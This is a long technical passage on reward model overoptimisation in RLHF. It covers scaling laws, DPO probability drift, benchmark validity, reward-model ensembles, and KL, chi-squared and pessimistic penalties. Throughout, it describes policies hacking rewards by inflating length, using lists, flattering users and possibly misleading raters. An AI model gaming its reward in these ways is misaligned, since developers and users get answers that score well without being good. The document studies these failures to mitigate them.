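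For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to 0.8 by $d = 10$, and at $d = 12.2$ the policy is back to its starting quality, although its proxy score may be higher than ever.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because it implies an infinitely steep gain at the start, so it can't be right there.

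The two peaks also show why KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change without affecting the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Why ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall

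Any imperfect measure disappoints when people select by it, an effect related to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But disappointment is different from decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true reward is then

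$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer's quality rises on average by half as much as its score, however far optimisation goes.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the reward model's training data, where the relation between the proxy and gold scores weakens. Noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall, so their curves alone don't prove this explanation.

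An imperfect reward model does not always make quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N works as well as it would with the true reward. With other patterns of error, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common.

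### How much more data helps

Policies optimised against larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew. In the illustration above, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raise the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

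More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues were surprised that a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical for both.

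Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their simplified setting, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has an intuitive explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the best that a developer can do is find the best of those, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by just 37%. Letting the policy drift further than the data can support brings no extra gain, so a sensible KL budget grows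 with the logarithm of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with newer models than Gao and colleagues had. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ clearly didn't fit. The experiments used best-of-N and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They also located each peak by consulting the gold model, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

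Their theory limits how much optimisation can improve answers, but it doesn't predict that further optimisation will make them worse. Their proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer about which the data contain no information gets an average score. Optimising this proxy can stop helping but can't do harm on average. Real reward models often score unfamiliar answers well above average, so developers try to detect such answers, for example by checking whether several reward models disagree about them.

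### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model in these experiments stands for the raters' judgement, and the experiments measure how far the proxy departs from it. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments can't detect answers that mislead the raters, so total overoptimisation in practice could be worse. The gold and proxy models may also make some of the same errors because both are language models trained on similar text. An answer that exploits a shared error would get high scores from both, and the measured fall in quality would be too small.

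Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings as the standard instead. Their data were summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. For mild optimisation, they derive a gain in human-rated quality of

$$A\,d + B\,d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J,$$

with $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence, $\rho$ the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, and $\sigma_J$ the standard deviation of those ratings. This is the same shape as the best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues found by experiment. The early gain depends on the correlation, but $B$ depends on how good the answers with extreme scores are. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore produce different curves.

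Using 30% of the rated items, Choi and colleagues could predict the gain on the other 70% more accurately than from $A$ alone. But they tested the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, below even the 0.19 of best-of-two, so the human ratings support the beginning of the curve but not its fall. In a small experiment with real DPO training, which they scored with a reward model, the gain was about half of what the idealised calculation implied.

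### The same problem without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but raters' comparisons determine its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, only for the answers being compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that with DPO, too, quality rises and then falls as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grows.

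DPO can shift probability to answers that no rater compared, because its loss depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one. Suppose both begin with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the policy writes the preferred answer half as often as before. The other 14.5 percentage points have gone to answers that no rater compared. The loss for this pair doesn't depend on how good those answers are, and a developer who watches only the loss won't see what they are.

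### Why high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Lambert and Calandra put the best accuracy at 60% to 75% in practice, but even much higher accuracy wouldn't show whether the reward model is safe to optimise. To judge that, a developer would need to know the regret, which is how much worse the trained policy is than the best one available.

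Accuracy is an average over test pairs, so rare answers hardly affect it. In the three-answer example, the reward model correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers, yet strong optimisation against it produces the worst possible policy. More generally, an answer that the reference model writes with probability $p$ appears in at most a fraction $2p$ of random pairs. If $p$ is one in a million, misranking all of those pairs lowers accuracy by at most 0.0002 percentage points. But if the reward model overrates such an answer, that answer can dominate the policy's output when β is small.

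Low error does offer some protection when optimisation is mild. If no answer becomes more than $C$ times as likely as before, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[|\text{error}|\big],$$

because each error counts for at most $C$ times as much. For best-of-16, $C$ is 16. In reinforcement learning with a small β, it can run to millions, and the guarantee becomes worthless. One would therefore expect accuracy to predict the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning.

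### Whether benchmarks predict the results of training

Results from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used test of reward models' accuracy, fit this expectation. Reward models' scores on it were a good guide to their performance in best-of-N sampling. For PPO, a high score was necessary for good performance but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training set-up.

Other benchmarks do worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the ranking of the results after optimisation. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. For PPO, the paper's new benchmark reached 0.37, while personalised versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM reached 0.03 and 0.14. Judging by the values, each ranking probably contained only about six reward models, so the correlations are imprecise, but none is high enough to give a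 developer much confidence in the benchmark.

The clearest failure is in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

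Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often made the right choice for a bad reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and gives a bulleted list of advice, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points gets the pair right, but a policy can learn to score well with that judge by using bullet points without kindness. Measured against reference explanations, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

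They then trained judges by rewarding a correct choice only when the explanation was also sound. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 47% to 29% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, with almost no change in accuracy. Policies trained with such judges also improved more. These results support their explanation better than a comparison of two judges could. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked whether other models' reasons matched them. A judge's stated reasons also may not be what determined its choice.

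Having a judge reason before it chooses does not by itself make it reliable for training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which reasoning judges consistently beat answer-only judges on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used the judges to train policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better policies, and that their vulnerability to particular exploits mattered more.

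*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. They can then train a reward model on answers from their own policy, so that it at least starts with data on the kind of answers it will score.

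## Combining several reward models

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models, usually between three and ten, whose scores the developer combines into one reward. The models are trained on the same comparisons from different random starts. Comparing their scores might reveal that a model is overrating an unfamiliar answer, which a single score can't show. All the models have to fit the raters' choices, so they give similar scores to familiar answers. The comparisons constrain scores for unfamiliar answers much less, so the models can disagree on them, and a large disagreement means that at least one model is wrong.

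Ideally, the spread of scores across reward models reflects only what the models haven't yet learned, not how much the raters disagree. If raters split evenly over two good poems, every well-trained reward model will predict an even split, so their predictions will match.

### Three rules for combining scores

If $k$ reward models give an answer the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the developer can use their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of their variance:

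$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 | 0.93 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| C (long and evasive) | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

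The mean favours A over B, while the other two rules favour B. Choosing B is right if A exploits a fault in the first two models. If A is instead an unusual but excellent answer that the third model misjudges, the cautious rules reject the better answer. C beats both under every rule because all three models have learned to overrate long answers, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

The scores also need a common zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. A reward model that scored every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the others did would almost never give the minimum score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards an average of zero.

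Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the ensemble's lower scores but pays for the shift in KL divergence, at a price of β per unit. The effective reward is then

$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

When β is very large, the adversary can't shift anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For answer A, the formula gives 0.84 at β = 10, about 0 at β = 1 and −0.89 at β = 0.1. The variance-penalised score nearly matches these values at β = 10 and β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is −8.4, far below any model's score. It is also noisy, because with five models the typical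 error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL weight from training as the adversary's β, so that developers wouldn't have to choose λ separately. Their paper is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the two values need not be equal.

### Evidence that ensembles prevent overoptimisation

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules with the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large gold reward model replaces human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data, but in different orders and with different random initializations of the final layer. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among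 raters.

With best-of-N, the minimum and the variance-penalised score showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 drafts, but the mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by up to 70% or 75% with noisy ones (the paper gives both figures). These gains were measured at the largest N, where the gold score from a single reward model may have fallen well below its peak, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably gain less from an ensemble.

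With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to stop it. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty to β = 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

They also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. When the policy optimised the mean score, the variance of the models' scores rose to between 2.5 and 3 times its starting value. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. This supports the basic idea, because the policy moved towards answers on which the models disagreed when nothing discouraged it.

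The results didn't depend much on the exact value of λ, and four or five models were usually enough. The experiment that tracked disagreement used λ = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the default rule that Hahami and colleagues propose would set λ to 50, which is far from any value that Coste and colleagues found to work.

### Exploits that survive every ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds to get 25 reward models for each size and task.

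The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as RLHF continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, because the preference data do not determine which of many equally accurate reward models a developer gets, and those models score the answers that optimisation favours differently.

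Ensembles helped, and differences in pretraining helped most. With best-of-N on the summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models produced these win rates against the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Typical single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

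Even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining failed to stop several exploits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list format rose to about half, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the raters' data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts, though raters had only slightly preferred these traits. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Combining the reward models made no difference because they favoured the same changes.

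Ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but still underestimate it far from the training data, because the models don't necessarily disagree where data is lacking. If five reward models have all learned to score longer answers higher up to 400 words, they may all still do so at 3,000 words.

### How the two results fit together

Both papers found that an ensemble usually does better than a typical single reward model. They disagree on whether it stops overoptimisation, probably in large part because their labels came from different sources. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model and added random errors. These errors have no pattern that every model could learn, so they affect each model somewhat differently, and combining the models removes part of their effect. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two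 of their three tasks. Those preferences contained consistent patterns, such as the slight tendency to favour longer summaries, which all the reward models learned and exaggerated.

The choice of judge also matters, because a gold model can share the reward models' errors and so miss some of the overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when their main judge, trained on the same preference data as the reward models, detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data.

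They also found little difference between the rules for combining scores. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall, whereas Coste and colleagues had found the cautious rules clearly better. Model size may partly explain the disagreement. Cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries, and Coste and colleagues mostly used even smaller ones.

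### Whether disagreement predicts error

If disagreement shows what reward models have yet to learn, a developer could save money by asking raters to label the pairs on which the models disagree most. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this by using an ensemble's disagreement to select 4,096 pairs of summaries for labelling from about 93,000. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

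To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from another model, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair and could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three models and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42 models, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they all started from one pretrained language model. A similar method had reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of simulated robotics and Atari tasks tested, which didn't involve pretrained language models. The later finding about pretraining seeds supports their explanation, though Gleave and Irving had tested only one task.

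Disagreement among reward models may be useful as a penalty even if it is a weak measure of their error. Choosing which pairs to label requires ranking ordinary pairs by how much the models would learn from them. A penalty only has to lower the scores of the few extreme answers that a policy would otherwise exploit, and the models may disagree much more on those answers.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each of the policy's answers with five separate reward models takes about five times as much memory and computing as using one. Pretraining five language models to make the reward models more diverse takes far more computing.

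*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, so only one model has to be run. This works because fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model stay close enough that averaging their weights also gives a good model. It would fail for models trained from scratch.

Averaging weights also reduces the influence of chance patterns. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of training runs learn some feature, averaging scores gives that feature a weight of $p$, while averaging weights gives it $p^2$. A useful feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts 81 times as much as a chance pattern that 10% learn when weights are averaged, but only 9 times as much when scores are averaged. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaging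 ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of six reward models, and a policy trained against the result beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. The AI labeller that judged the comparisons had also supplied the training preferences, so this shows only that the policy satisfied that labeller better. Quality still fell eventually, though later when more models were averaged. The method can't combine models with different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful, and it leaves no separate scores whose disagreement could be penalised. It also doesn't reduce a bias that every run learns, because it scales a feature by $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that a run learns the feature. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models rely on length, their average probably will too.

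Other methods share most of the network between ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share one language model but have separate final layers, and takes the minimum of their rewards. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, often less than 1% of the size of the original model. Normally trained adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favours differences between them. They then subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, and found this penalty crucial for limiting overoptimisation. In their dialogue experiment, though, the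 gold model was an uncertain standard, because it had 3 billion parameters and the reward model it was used to check had 7 billion. They chose this gold model because it had been trained on more data.

A single trained reward model can also provide uncertainty estimates, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compared several methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the reward model's size and starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Most earlier work had started from general language models, but models already tuned to score answers would have been better. The comparison measured the accuracy and calibration of the reward models, not the quality of policies trained on them.

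### How much correlated errors cost

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble gains when its members make similar mistakes. If each of $k$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right).$$

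An ensemble of $k$ models with correlation $\rho$ is therefore equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 2. Afrin and Shihab measured panels of four real models and found that a panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

If the models have no constant differences in how they score a prompt, the expected variance of their scores for an answer is

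$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

As the reward models' errors become more alike, the error of their mean score grows and their disagreement shrinks. A developer who treats close agreement as a sign of safety would therefore be most reassured when averaging the scores removes little of the error.

Afrin and Shihab then ask how far a search can exploit the remaining error. If best-of-N picks the draft with the highest mean score, that score exceeds the draft's true quality by at most

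$$\sqrt{2v\log N}$$

on average, leaving aside any constant error that applies equally to all answers to the prompt. With $\sigma = 1$, a correlation of 0.5 and 16 drafts, this limit is 2.35 for one model, 1.82 for five and 1.67 for an unlimited number. Raising N from 16 to 65,536 doubles all three limits.

The result holds only if the models' scores are on the same scale and very large errors are no more frequent than under a normal distribution with the assumed variance. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the condition on errors must still hold after each step. This is hard to justify for a policy in training, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward models overrate. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover training in which the condition fails.

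In their main comparison, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and tested six ways of combining or selecting the scores. None chose correct answers clearly more often than the plain mean. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overestimation of the chosen answers. But the mean still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, and for another 27% it picked a wrong answer when at least one of the 32 was correct. The attempts came from a very weak model with 360 million parameters, so little can be inferred from these percentages about stronger ones. Afrin and Shihab note that nobody has established whether their findings hold for models of frontier size. The other ensemble experiments also used models far smaller than today's leading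 chatbots.

### Why an ensemble can't remove the raters' bias

With $j$ again for the raters' judgement and $q$ for true quality, write a model's score as $r_i = j + c + u_i$, where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_i$ is the model's own error. The error of their mean is then

$$\bar r - q = (j - q) + c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i.$$

Adding models shrinks only the last term. More comparisons from the same raters can reduce $c$ but not $j - q$.

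If raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 73% of the time, every reward model that learns this preference perfectly scores the flattering answer one point higher. Because the models agree, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score all keep that one-point gap. Using models with different pretraining doesn't help, because the preference is in the data, and better training only makes the models agree on it more closely.

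The scores also can't show that a bias exists. Afrin and Shihab prove that lowering an answer's true quality and raising every model's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. A developer who sees only the scores therefore can't tell an excellent answer from one that every model overrates. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key, the result of running a program or the judgement of someone better informed than the raters.

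Another AI model may not be good enough for this purpose. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to show which judge is right.

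## Limiting drift and collecting fresh labels

Combining reward models can't show how raters would judge answers that no rater has seen. A developer can either keep the policy close to answers that raters have judged or ask raters to judge its current answers. Staying close costs little, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Each round of new labels costs money and gives the policy another chance to mislead the raters.

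### What a KL penalty limits

The KL penalty in the standard objective limits how far the policy's answer probabilities move on average, in any direction. Suppose again that the reference model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers. A policy that endorses it every time, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence from the reference model of only log(1/0.3) = 1.2, compared with about 1.8 for best-of-16. The penalty therefore does little to prevent training from amplifying a bad behavior that the reference model already has.

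KL divergence is an average, so it can also stay small when the policy occasionally gives extreme answers. Suppose the policy gives an answer 1% of the time that the reference model would give once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The KL divergence is then about 0.08, less than half that of best-of-two sampling. How much this matters depends on how high the reward model might score such an answer.

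### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when such rare answers make the KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. They prove that if errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed over the reference model's answers, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

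To construct such a policy, pick a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers above it to $c/t$. These answers add at least about $c$ to the average reward, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed gain in reward shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy whose answers score above 10,000 once in a thousand times gains at least 10 points of reward at a KL divergence of 0.02. Raising the threshold to a million cuts the KL divergence needed for the same gain to 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

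If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average quality as that model, even as its proxy reward grows without limit.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β falls. But independence is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for mediocre answers, so mediocre answers get the highest scores. They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

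They also measured the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for extreme inputs found a string that scored only 1.9 points above average. Llama is so unlikely to write this string that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama and gain about 0.02 points of average reward.

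No search could cover all possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. But even with heavy-tailed errors, training would have to find the answers that get extreme rewards. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, the reference model writes them once in a trillion times, so they would practically never come up in sampling. The theorem is better evidence of what a KL penalty can't guarantee than of what goes wrong in current training. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues note that a cap causes trouble where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no reason to avoid enormous losses.

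### A chi-squared penalty

A different measure of drift makes rare answers much more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The once-in-a-million answer that the policy writes 1% of the time adds 0.08 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. If the proxy reward has finite variance, its average can't rise by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the policy can't gain unlimited reward while barely drifting.

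Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this measure. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ over the reference model's answers, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1 gains at least half a standard deviation of true reward. If it drifts to a divergence of 4 and its proxy gain reaches only 1.2 standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward is zero. But the developer has to know the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe directly.

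In the RLHF experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Nearly all the benefit came from using either penalty, and the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between KL runs. However, the chi-squared penalty was more consistent and worked over a wider range of weights, which matters to a developer who can't use the true reward to choose a weight.

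Whether a penalty applies to changes in a policy's actions or in the situations it reaches may matter more for AI agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses did not improve on the reference policy, but penalising changes in the situations reached, including glucose levels, improved on it greatly. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same.

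### Pessimistic versions of DPO

DPO needs protection too, since it can shift probability to answers that no rater compared. Pessimistic versions treat poorly covered answers as worse than they look. Theorists judge such methods by how well the data must cover the answers. For a policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match, coverage of one prompt is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)} = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{data}}),$$

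where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. A pessimistic method needs this to be small only for $\pi^*$. The known guarantees for ordinary DPO need it to be small for every possible policy, including ones that write answers nobody would want.

Two earlier methods achieve this, one by adding a chi-squared penalty to DPO and the other by adding ordinary supervised training. Both require the developer to know, at least approximately, where the data came from. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often don't. For example, the public dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from GPT-4, and outsiders can't look up the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to them.

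Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. Apart from a correction for each prompt, an answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any adapted model gives it. For example, if one model gives an answer 50% and another gives it 2%, PEPO uses the 2%, then rescales.

On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the chi-squared method and 70% and 72% for DPO with supervised training.

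PEPO makes answers slower to generate because several models have to agree on them. The exact procedure draws an answer from one model and accepts or rejects it according to the others. This takes longest on prompts where the models disagree, so the main experiments used an approximation that combined the models word by word. Adding models leaves less data for each, and beyond a point quality fell. The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of answers, so it gives little indication of how much data a real language model needs. PEPO also doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

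### Training for the worst nearby data

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for shifts in the data. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) assume that the data will shift, mainly because users' prompts change, but will stay within a chosen distance of the training data. A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the probability has moved. For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the weights within that distance that make the loss largest, then trains on the reweighted batch. In effect, this moves weight from the easiest examples to the hardest.

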